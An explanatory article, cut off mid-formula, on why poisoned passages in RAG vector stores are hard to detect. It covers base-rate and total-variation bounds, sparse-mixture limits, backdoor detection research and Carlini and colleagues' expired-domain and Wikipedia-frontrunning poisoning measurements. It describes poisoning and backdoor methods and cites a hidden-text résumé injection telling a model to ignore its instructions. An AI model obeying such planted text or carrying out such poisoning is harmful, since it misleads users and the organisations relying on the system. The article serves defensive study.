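# Why poisoned documents in a vector store are hard to detect

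## What a vector store does and how a document can poison it

A vector store is a database that holds passages of text, each with a list of numbers representing its meaning, and returns the passages closest in meaning to a question. Companies use vector stores to give language models, the programs behind chatbots, information that the models did not learn in training, such as this month's prices or a firm's internal rules. Software retrieves the relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Because the answers depend on the text in the store, a person who can add a few passages can change the answers users get. Such passages are hard to find afterwards because they can look like all the others.

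### From document to answer

An online shop's help desk might use a language model to answer customers. The shop has manuals, policy pages and old correspondence, but most of this material is irrelevant to any one question, so the software first cuts each document into passages. Engineers measure passages in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested passages of 512 and 768 tokens, a few hundred words each. Neighbouring passages shared 64 or 100 tokens, which keeps a sentence at a boundary from losing its context.

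Next, a separate model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In an example from the security company Snyk's *RAGPoison* (2025), software cut *Alice in Wonderland* into 179 sections and computed 384 numbers for each. A search for "Alice siblings" then returned the passage in which Alice sits by her sister on the bank, although that passage doesn't contain the word "siblings".

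When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a list of numbers too. The retriever, the component that does the searching, scores every passage by how close its embedding is to the question's. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) writes the score of a text T for a question Q as Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts (often the same one) and Sim is a measure of similarity. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction.

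An example with two-number embeddings is enough to show how the ranking works. Suppose a customer asks "How long do I have to send something back?" and the encoder turns the question into (0.80, 0.60). The store holds three passages with invented embeddings. All the embeddings have length 1, so we don't need to divide by their lengths.

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
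| "Customers may return an item for a full refund within 30 days of delivery." | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| "Standard delivery takes three to five working days." | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 |
| "To reset a password, follow the link on the sign-in page." | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 |

The first score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. With k = 2, the model receives the refund rule and the delivery times, and it can ignore the delivery times.

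Suppose we add a fourth passage, identical to the first except that it has "90 days" instead of "30 days". The two texts share nearly every word, so their embeddings will be close together. If the new embedding is (0.65, 0.76), its score is 0.98, so it ranks first and the delivery passage drops out of the top two. With a real encoder, it might just as easily rank slightly below the passage with the true rule. Either way, the score measures how close a passage is to the question, not whether it matches the shop's actual refund policy.

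In the last step, the software pastes the retrieved text into the prompt, the full input to the model. The process can work even with loosely related search phrases. In Snyk's example, when asked for the name of the cat in the book, the model wrote its own search phrases, including "popular cat names 2025", and the search still returned the Cheshire Cat. The database record for each section held the name of the source file and an identifier for whoever had created it, but in the prompt that Snyk prints, the retrieved text carries only a source number.

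### What makes a document poisoned

A poisoned document is one that an adversary has added or altered to change what a system answers or learns. This definition depends on the adversary's purpose and the document's effect, neither of which is stated in the text.

Whether an incorrect sentence is poison depends on why it was put in the store. The shop's refund limit is 30 days, but a sentence in its store says "90 days". A clerk may have mistyped the number, or the page may be left over from a past Christmas when the shop offered 90 days. Or a fraudster may have added the sentence to get refunds on well-used goods. Only the last case is poisoning, but the sentence is identical in all three, so nobody can tell them apart from the sentence alone.

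Philosophers who study disinformation have met this problem too. Søe, in *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation*, argues that intention, not truth or falsity, separates disinformation from misinformation. Hayward (2021), in *Conceptualizing Disinformation*, adds that falsity and intent call for different kinds of inquiry. Ordinary empirical methods can establish that a statement is false, but an intent to deceive is much harder to establish, if anyone can do so reliably at all. An employee who looks up the refund policy will learn that the sentence is wrong but not who wanted it there.

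A poisoned document can also be accurate. Hayward observes that skilled propagandists stay as close to the truth as they can. A passage that accurately reports that managers have sometimes granted refunds after 90 days could achieve much of what the fraudster wants. Hayward suggests that a listener in a conversation can press a speaker to spell out what a remark was meant to convey, but a passage in a database has no speaker to question.

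Reading a poisoned passage also isn't enough to tell what effect it will have, because that depends on the rest of the system. Pereira and colleagues ran the same kind of planted passage through 432 configurations. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of retrieving a poisoned one by about nine percentage points. Using a retriever that follows links between documents, rather than one that matches words, lowered that chance by about 17 points. The effect also depends on the language model. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, gave five models 700 multiple-choice exam questions, and in some of the runs every retrievable passage had a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one. In those runs, Claude Opus 4.6 still answered about 75% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B, which had done better than Opus without retrieval, answered about 30% correctly.

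Yang and colleagues used wrong passages to represent the errors that any knowledge base collects without an attacker, such as data-entry mistakes, conflicting versions, and figures that nobody updated after a policy change. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, scored 99% with clean passages but 27% with wrong ones, below the 42% it scored without retrieval. An honest error can therefore do as much harm as a planted one, and a bad answer does not show which of them caused it.

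The shop wants to remove both accidental errors and deliberately planted passages, but sources differ on whether both count as poisoning. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, includes unintentional contamination. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, applies the word to malicious modification and deliberate insertion. The narrower sense is more useful for a question about detection, because a clerk's typing errors are untargeted and do not change when the shop installs a better filter, while an adversary picks the question to corrupt, words the passage to pass whatever checks the shop is likely to run, and can try again after a failure.

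Passages that carry open instructions to the model are easier to detect. OWASP describes a résumé with white text on a white background that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and recommend the candidate. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because applications feed data and instructions to a language model through the same channel, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. But a refund policy has no reason to contain orders to a machine, so their presence in the text is a sign of tampering. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies that detected such injections reliably and with few false alarms. An adversary can do without them. According to MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, content written to be retrieved may accompany a prompt injection or stand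 alone. The 90-day sentence stands alone and gives no orders. It influences the answer as every legitimate passage does, by supplying a fact.

### A poisoned store and a poisoned model

"Poisoning" can also mean an attack on training data, which takes effect in a different place. NIST distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker controls, which is either the training data or the documents and web pages that a system takes in while it runs. OWASP's 2026 list also separates "data and model poisoning" from "vector and embedding weaknesses", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

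During training, a model adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, in response to the text it processes. A poisoned document affects these numbers, and its effect is mixed with the effects of all the other training text. Deleting the document afterwards does not change the trained model. The document may also create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. NIST reports that backdoors in pre-trained models can survive later fine-tuning and safety training.

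Poisoning a vector store does not change the model, so the adversary needs no access to it. This matters when the model comes from a large company with good security. The poisoned passage can take effect as soon as the software has indexed it. But the damage is reversible, because once the shop deletes the passage, later answers do not draw on it. The shop has to delete every copy, including any created by the overlap between neighbouring passages, and it cannot take back the answers it has already given. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding which passages to delete, since deleting them is easy.

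### The ways in

MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* describes the basic attack as placing manipulated documents somewhere that the system indexes. For most organisations, that includes many places. A help desk may crawl public web pages, such as manufacturers' sites and product forums, and anyone can put up a page. It may also copy from sources that users edit, such as Wikipedia, the example Zou and colleagues give, or a shop's own customer wiki.

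Poisoned text can also enter through the organisation's daily work. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* lists email, shared drives such as OneDrive and Google Drive, and ticketing systems such as Jira, along with screenshots and invoices from which software extracts the text. MITRE is describing hidden instructions, but a false statement of fact can enter the same way. Support tickets are especially exposed because they exist to let strangers send text to the company, and a help desk that learns from resolved tickets will index some of that text.

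Finally, the attacker may be an employee with the right to edit documents, or may have stolen such an employee's password. A passage added from that account carries a real colleague's name. Both OWASP and Zou and colleagues name insiders as a source of poisoned data.

Apart from the stolen password, none of this requires breaking anything. The intake works as designed, and the bad passage goes through the same cutting and embedding as the good ones. Research on this stage has concentrated far more on attacks than on defences. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of the 64 attack papers it reviewed act on the stored knowledge before retrieval, compared with four of the 56 defence papers. Most of the other defences act later, and Xu and colleagues point out that many of these rely on poison looking anomalous, while attackers have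 moved towards fluent text that fits its surroundings.

### Five passages in a million

The shop's help desk might realistically have a store of 1,000,000 passages. In this example, an adversary has written five of them, which give the refund period as 90 days. All five follow the house style, with the usual headings and courteous tone. They are grammatical, stay on topic, and contain no instructions to the model. Zou and colleagues also used five texts per question in their best-known experiment. If the retriever returns five passages at a time, all five could be planted.

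The other 999,995 passages are clean, meaning that no adversary placed or altered them, but they are not all correct. Some contain typing errors, some are superseded drafts, and perhaps a few are old pages that also contain "90 days".

Suppose the shop now uses per-document inspection, in which a program called a detector reads each passage by itself and flags those it judges to be poisoned. The detector's true-positive rate is the share of poisoned passages that it flags. If it flags four of the five, the rate is 80%. Its false-positive rate is the share of the 999,995 clean passages that it flags. An old page with an honest mistake counts as a false positive if the detector flags it, even though the shop may find the flag useful. The base rate is the share of all inspected passages that are poisoned, here five in a million, or one in 200,000.

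The first two rates describe the detector, and the base rate describes the store. An employee looking at a flagged passage wants to know how likely it is to be poison. That probability depends on all three rates, and when poison is this rare, the base rate has a very large effect on it.

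## What theory proves about inspecting documents one at a time

A detector can always catch more poison by flagging more passages. But a detector that flags every passage in the store is useless, because its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 100%. A detector is useful only to the extent that its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate. The gap between the two rates has an upper limit that depends only on how much poisoned text differs from clean text, so a better detector cannot exceed it.

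### How far apart the two rates can get

Let C(x) be the probability that a clean passage has the text x, and P(x) the probability that a poisoned passage does. The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions C and P is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a poisoned passage falls in the set and the probability that a clean one does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

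The limit takes two lines to prove:

1. A detector that reads one passage at a time flags some set of texts F, so its true-positive rate is P(F) and its false-positive rate is C(F).
2. The gap P(F) − C(F) is at most TV, because TV is the largest such difference over all sets.

A detector that makes some decisions at random is an average of detectors like this, so the limit covers it too. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) use the bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* to study detectors of machine-written text, but they note that it holds for any two distributions.

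Suppose TV is 0.05 and the shop will accept a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The true-positive rate is then at most 5.1%, so even the best possible detector would miss about 949 of 1,000 poisoned passages. To catch 90% of the poisoned passages with a false-positive rate of 1%, the shop would need a TV of at least 0.89, which means very little overlap between poisoned and clean text.

A detector can also do much worse than the bound allows. Imagine that there are only three kinds of passage, and that a detector can tell them apart perfectly:

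| Kind of passage | Share of clean passages | Share of poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|
| In the house style | 70% | 75% |
| Informal | 20% | 17% |
| With typing errors | 10% | 8% |

Here TV is 0.05 again. The detector achieves the full gap of five percentage points by flagging everything in the house style, including 70% of the clean passages. It can lower the false-positive rate to 0.1% by flagging one house-style passage in 700 at random, but it then catches about 0.11% of the poison, far below 5.1%.

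A detector could reach 5.1% roughly when one poisoned passage in 20 contains something that never occurs in clean text and the other poisoned passages look clean. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a case along these lines in which a detector meets the bound exactly. No general bound could therefore be tighter, but the detector in this case meets it because the adversary is occasionally careless.

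*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half the texts come from each source, the best possible detector is wrong ½(1 − TV) of the time. With a TV distance of 0.05, that is 47.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Perfect detection is possible only if no text could come from both sources. A clerk could also type the sentence with "90 days", so perfect detection is impossible here.

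Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned item higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that the AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. When TV is 0.05, this limit is about 55%.

The argument depends on the 0.05, which is an assumption. Sadasivan and colleagues say that estimating the true distance between two sources of text from a finite sample is extremely hard. They do have evidence that rewriting can remove much of what a detector relies on. They took passages of about 300 tokens with a watermark, a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words, and had a second model paraphrase them repeatedly. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the watermark detector caught 99.8% of the original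 passages, 80.7% after one round of paraphrasing and fewer than 20% after five. Human raters gave 70% of the paraphrases high marks for preserving the content. This was not a test of poison detection, because a detector's designer adds a watermark on purpose. But an adversary who wants to change the shop's refund period can also reword the text freely, as long as the meaning survives.

A large distance would not guarantee detection either, because TV covers every possible test, including tests that no computer could finish. A language model that picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure whose output only looks random, can produce only a limited set of texts. A detector could in principle recognise those texts almost perfectly, but Sadasivan and colleagues argue that this would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The relevant distance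 for practical detectors covers only tests that run in a reasonable time, and it can be far smaller than TV.

### Five poisoned passages and ten thousand false alarms

Suppose the shop has a good detector, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. By the bound, this requires a TV of at least 0.94. The store still holds 1,000,000 passages, five of them planted. On average, the detector flags 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 planted passages and 0.01 × 999,995, or about 10,000, clean ones, so only about one flagged passage in 2,100 is planted. An employee who spent a minute on each flagged passage would need more than 160 hours to check them all, and might not recognise the planted ones.

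The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If π is the base rate, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Schnell gives an example with less extreme numbers. A detector catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are machine-written, about 16% of the detector's alarms are real. If half are machine-written, 95% of the same detector's alarms are real.

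How low would the shop's false-positive rate have to be for half the alarms to be real? The expected number of false alarms must fall to 4.75, so

f = 4.75 / 999,995 ≈ 0.000475%.

That is one clean passage in about 210,500, a rate some 2,100 times lower than 1%. The shop would also have trouble verifying that a detector was this accurate. If a detector raises no alarm on m passages known to be clean, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below roughly 3/m. To confirm a rate of one in 210,500, the shop would need about 630,000 passages that it already knew to be clean, and if it had those, it would have little need for the detector.

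The same problem arises if the employee ranks the passages by suspicion and reads only the top of the list. Reading the 100 most suspicious passages amounts to choosing a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. If TV is 0.05, those 100 will contain at most 0.25 planted passages on average, so most of the time the employee would read all 100 and find no planted passages.

Inspecting fewer passages helps if the shop knows which ones to inspect. Suppose 200 passages mention the refund period, including the five planted ones. Applied to these alone, the detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce, on average, 4.75 hits and about two false alarms, which is a good result. But until a customer complains about a wrong answer, the shop has no reason to check passages about refunds rather than those about warranties or delivery charges.

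### Why statistics over the whole store do not help

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) argues that machine-generated text can be easier to detect when many passages are examined together. For example, a hundred posts might be enough to tell whether a Twitter account belongs to a person or a bot, even if one post is not. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between a batch of human posts and a batch of machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow.

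Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are often correlated and that a detector may not get many samples. The shop has a more basic problem, because its store mixes five planted passages with 999,995 others, whereas every post in the Twitter example comes from the same source. To judge the five passages as a batch, the shop would need to know which ones share an author. If it did, the distance could rise from 0.05 for a single passage to at most 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23, for five independent ones.

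Without that knowledge, the shop can still try the easier task of checking whether the store contains any poison at all, perhaps by counting flags. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a clean store of a million passages produces about 10,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 100. Replacing five clean passages with poisoned ones raises the expected count by 4.7, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

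Another statistic might do better than a count, so we need an argument that covers every statistic. Statisticians call this problem sparse mixture detection. Health officials face it when they try to notice an outbreak while few people are infected. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) sets it up as a choice between two hypotheses. Either all n items come from the clean distribution C, or each item has a small probability ε of coming from another distribution, here P.

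The argument uses a second measure of the difference between P and C, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (P(x) − C(x))² / C(x),

where the sum runs over all texts x. Dividing by C(x) gives a lot of weight to texts that an adversary writes often and honest people almost never write. The rest takes three steps.

1. In a poisoned store, a passage has the text x with probability (1 − ε)C(x) + εP(x). This differs from C(x) by ε(P(x) − C(x)), so the chi-squared divergence of one passage from a clean one is ε²χ². Squaring makes a small share of poison count for very little.
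2. For n independent passages, one plus the divergence of the whole store is (1 + ε²χ²)ⁿ. This is at most e raised to the power nε²χ².
3. The square of the total variation distance is at most a quarter of the chi-squared divergence, an inequality that *Robust Testing in High-Dimensional Sparse Models* (2022) uses for a similar purpose. The distance between a clean store and a poisoned one is therefore at most ½√(exp(nε²χ²) − 1).

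When nε²χ² is small, this distance is close to zero. The two-line proof applies to whole stores as well as single passages, so no test can then distinguish a poisoned store from a clean one much better than guessing.

In the shop's case, nε² is 1,000,000 × 0.000005², or 0.000025. A test could use only the flags from the detector with rates of 95% and 1%. For these flags, χ² is (0.95 − 0.01)² / (0.01 × 0.99), about 89, so nε²χ² is about 0.0022 and the distance is at most 0.024. However the shop analysed its flags, its chance of raising an alarm would be at most 2.4 percentage points higher for a poisoned store than for a clean one. For the bound to permit a gap of 50 points, χ² would have to be about 28,000, or the adversary would have to plant far more text. With 1,000 poisoned passages in the million, nε² would be 1 and even a modest χ² could be enough to reveal the poisoning, but an adversary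 who needs only five passages has no reason to plant that many.

The bound is useless if χ² is huge, and χ² is infinite if some poisoned text could never occur in a clean store, because C(x) is zero for that text. Cai and Wu note that the best test is then trivial, since one such giveaway proves the store is poisoned. If each of the shop's five planted passages independently had a 5% chance of containing a giveaway, at least one would contain one in about 23% of attacks.

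The theory is less discouraging for cases in between. Cai and Wu review one in which the scores of clean items follow a bell curve and the scores of the others follow the same curve shifted upwards. For five items in a million, their formula (which is exact only as the number of items grows without limit) implies that some test can succeed once the shift exceeds about 3.5 standard deviations. If the shop's detector worked by setting a threshold on scores like these, its rates of 95% and 1% would correspond to a shift of about 4. The most extreme scores from such a detector might therefore contain just enough information to hint at poison, but counting flags discards that information.

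A test called higher criticism looks for poison by comparing the number of scores above each possible threshold with the number expected in clean data, and finding the largest discrepancy relative to chance. The shop does not need to know how much poison there is or how far the scores have shifted, but it does need to know how clean scores behave far out in the tail, where scores from a store full of old drafts and odd customer emails are least predictable.

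Even from a successful test, the shop would learn only that there was poison somewhere. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) treats finding the affected items as a separate task and notes that in many applications the signal is too weak to identify them consistently. The paper also extends the detection limits, under some technical conditions, from single numbers to more general data. This matters because a passage or an embedding is not a single number, and without the extension the difficulty might seem to come from reducing each passage to a score.

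### When a planted pattern looks like a natural one

So far we have assumed that someone knows what clean documents look like. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, ask what a defender can do without that knowledge. They study backdoor attacks on image classifiers, so the poisoned "documents" are labelled training pictures. The adversary adds a trigger, such as a small red square, to a few of these pictures and labels them "dog". The trained model then tends to label any picture with a red square "dog".

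Many defences treat the altered pictures as outliers and borrow methods from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from data when an adversary controls a small share of it. But the guarantees for those methods depend on strong assumptions about the rest of the data, such as that it roughly follows a bell curve. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, we know almost nothing about whether collections of photographs meet such assumptions.

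They give two examples to show why this matters. In the first, they took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats. They left the labels unchanged, so the altered pictures were still correctly labelled "cat". A model trained on these pictures was then more likely to classify any picture as a cat if they added a hat to it. It is unclear whether a detector should have flagged the altered pictures, because their labels were correct and cats in hats also appear in ordinary photographs.

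The second example leaves the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and a model trained on the ordinary data will label a picture of something else "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to it. Other researchers had found that deer antlers have the same effect in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. By most definitions the ball is a backdoor, although nobody planted it. The data are the same whether or not an adversary intends to exploit the ball, so the total variation distance between the two cases is zero, and any detector that sees only the data must return the same verdict in both.

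Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with the two examples, not a formal theorem. The tennis ball is the stronger example because it leaves a detector nothing to find. The hats are less clear-cut because pasting them in changes the data, though the researchers call the altered pictures at least somewhat realistic and suggest that more careful photo editing could make them look unmodified even to a human. Two examples are still enough to refute the idea that a detector could work against every attack without assuming anything.

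If every defence must make an assumption, an adversary can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four families by the assumptions they make.

| What the defence assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representation | An adversary who knows about the defence designs poison that mixes with the clean examples |
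| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | The adversary uses a trigger of another form that is still hard to notice, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model to classify clean ones | The adversary poisons pictures that have correct labels, and these do help |
| The features a model needs each appear in more examples than the adversary can alter | Many useful features appear in only a few examples, so the defence can guarantee safety only against small amounts of poison if the model is to stay accurate |

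Vector store detectors that look for outlying embeddings need something like the first assumption, and those that look for improbable wording need something like the second. The fourth assumption is especially doubtful for the shop, because its refund rule may appear in a single passage, which five planted ones would outnumber.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose their own assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any property that a picture either has or lacks, such as containing a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on pictures with the feature when exactly k of its training pictures have it. The strength of the feature at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the improvement from one more example. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in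 it changes very little.

This is a better assumption than the other four because the adversary cannot violate it without weakening the attack. Before the attack, the model does not respond to the trigger, so g(0) is low. For the attack to work, g must be high once all the poisoned pictures are included, so the strength must be large at some point in between. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a more effective backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the trigger first.

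To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training pictures, then estimated how much training on each picture affects a model's output on every other picture. Training on a picture with a strong trigger helps the model on other pictures with the same trigger, so the detector searches for the group whose members have the largest total effect on each other. An exact search would take far too long, so they ran an approximate search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. They gave higher scores to pictures that appeared in more of the resulting groups and removed the 10% with the highest scores.

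They tested the detector on eight attacks, which poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the pictures. Its AUROC ranged from 74% to 96%. Without a defence, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of pictures containing the trigger. After they removed the pictures the detector flagged and retrained the models, this rose to between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

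These results are good, but an earlier defence, which assumes that poisoned pictures do not help with clean ones, did better on triggered pictures in six of the eight cases. The new detector's advantage is that it never failed badly, whereas the earlier one reached only 71% against an attack that used correctly labelled pictures.

The new assumption also failed in one attack with 5% poison. A random half of the data already contained so many poisoned pictures that adding another made no difference, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random subsets of 30% instead. They found the cause by examining how the models behaved on the poisoned pictures, which a real defender could not have done without knowing which pictures were poisoned.

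The method seems unlikely to transfer to the shop. The lowest share of poison in these tests was 3,000 times the share in the shop's store, and removing the most suspicious 10% would delete 100,000 passages. The method's assumption can also fail in a vector store, because a genuine passage can have as strong an effect as a planted one. If the shop's refund rule appears only once, adding that passage changes the answer from a guess to "30 days", as the shop intended.

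### What the proofs leave out

All of these results concern detectors that examine only the data. Schnell points out that the bound describes what one can learn from a particular observation, and that a different observation makes a different experiment. With a record of who logged in and when, for example, a detector might distinguish a fraudster's edit from a clerk's mistake. If the shop keeps a signed copy of its refund policy elsewhere, it can check the passage against that copy. Neither check contradicts the theorem, because neither relies on the passage alone.

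Khaddaj and colleagues also tested only image classifiers, not text or retrieval systems. Their accuracy figures do not apply to vector stores, but their logical point does, because a fact planted in a store can be identical to an honest mistake.

Stronger impossibility results exist, but they concern a different adversary. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a model for a client and secretly builds in a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the paper proves that for certain kinds of model, no efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained one, even if the client can inspect the whole model and its training data. This adversary controls the training procedure and tampers with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that an adversary who only poisoned the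 data would probably not achieve this strict undetectability, because existing defences find such poison as outliers in a model's internal representation.

Khaddaj and colleagues tried one of those defences against eight attacks, and in three of them the defended model was correct on fewer than a third of triggered pictures. The two findings are compatible because an attack is undetectable in the strict sense only if it beats every efficient test, but it could harm the shop by beating only the test the shop uses.

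The most important limit is that an adversary cannot choose the poisoned text freely, because a planted passage has to rank among the top-k for some question and the model has to base its answer on that passage over any true ones retrieved with it. Both requirements may force the passage to differ from ordinary text. A passage written to match one question closely may repeat more of the question's wording than a normal policy page would. It also has to contain or imply a claim that the true passages do not.

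If the shop knew which fact was under attack, it could easily see that last difference by listing every passage that gives a refund period and looking at the ones that disagree. Among refund passages, TV might be close to 1. The adversary benefits because the shop does not know which of its many facts to check, and because old prices, expired offers and special cases make honest passages disagree as well.

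The sparse-mixture argument also has a gap because it treats passages as independent. Five passages written to support the same false answer are not independent and probably resemble one another, so a detector that compared passages could look for such clusters. It would have to distinguish them from the clusters found in any store, such as successive drafts of a page or neighbouring passages with overlapping text.

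## Measurements of live web data by Carlini and colleagues

The calculations so far assume that five planted passages are already in the store. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an adversary can get false data into a collection that other people use in the first place. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that this was possible and studied how much harm the data would do or whether a detector would flag it. Carlini and colleagues instead measured expired domain names, download logs and edit histories.

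Carlini and colleagues studied data for training models, most of it images. A help desk's vector store can have the same weakness, because it also copies material from pages that someone else controls. A page may change after an employee inspects it and before the software copies it.

### Buying the addresses behind old pictures

Many large picture datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, is a fixed list of about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. The maintainers don't distribute the pictures themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so people who want to train a model download them from the original sites, perhaps years after the list was compiled. The sites may have changed by then.

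The operator of a site leases its domain name, such as example.com, and if the operator stops paying, anyone can take over the lease. The new holder can return any picture at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset from then on will receive it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one version of the data and later downloaders see another. The adversary can't change the captions, which are part of the list, or add addresses to it.

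To find out how much of the data was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it did not exist. They then checked which expired domains a registrar (a company that leases out domain names) was offering, leaving out those that speculators already held. They ranked the remaining domains by pictures per dollar and worked out what share of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The table gives the results for six datasets. The figures in the last two columns are lower limits.

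| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

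Older datasets have generally lost more of their domains, but new ones are not safe either. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy control of 0.1% of it. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse. An adversary with a smaller budget would start with the domains that host the most images per dollar. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost at most $60 a year.

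Expired domains are useful to an adversary only if people still download the dataset's pictures from them. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six domains from each dataset, the three with the most pictures and three at random, and logged the requests to them for twelve months. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from search engines and other crawlers. To pick out real downloads, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on the six domains, with at least one from each, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests. For CC-3M, this filter reduced the monthly count of visiting computers from 2,401 to 64.

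The order of the requests was further evidence that visitors were downloading the datasets. Each dataset lists its addresses in random order, and most visitors to the domains from one of them, Conceptual 12M, requested the pictures in exactly that order, which is hard to explain unless they were working through the list. In total, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered every picture request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a false picture.

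Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained a model that computes embeddings for both pictures and texts, so that a picture's embedding is close to that of its caption. They chose ten false labels, such as "apple", and matched each with a picture of something else. For each label, they found 1,000 captions that contained it and belonged to pictures on cheap expired domains, and replaced those pictures with the chosen one. The trained model gave the chosen picture the false label in 60% of cases. In a second version of the attack, they paired harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marks as unsafe, and 90% of the pictures then set off a filter for unsafe images. Each attack altered 0.00025% of the dataset.

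The test shows that an adversary who controls only the pictures can do harm. A thousand copies of one picture are easy to notice, and a search for duplicates would probably find them, so the test was not one of concealment.

The committee that accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where nobody verifies that a downloaded file is the original, and that it exposes no flaw in any established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that this condition held for every large dataset of the past decade. PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes, short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file, but nearly all the download programs people used did not check them. The committee is right that the attack breaks no security mechanism, but for anyone who runs a help desk, it matters more whether the mechanism is in use.

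### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia's volunteers reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. However, developers of language models use snapshots rather than the live site. These are complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes on a schedule. If a false edit is on a page when the copying program reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later. Making such an edit shortly before the page is copied is called frontrunning.

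The adversary needs to know when the program will reach a given article. In 2022, the foundation copied the English Wikipedia twice a month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in a fixed order, and a full run took nearly a day. Because the pace hardly changed from one run to the next, Carlini and colleagues could estimate the time for article i as

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

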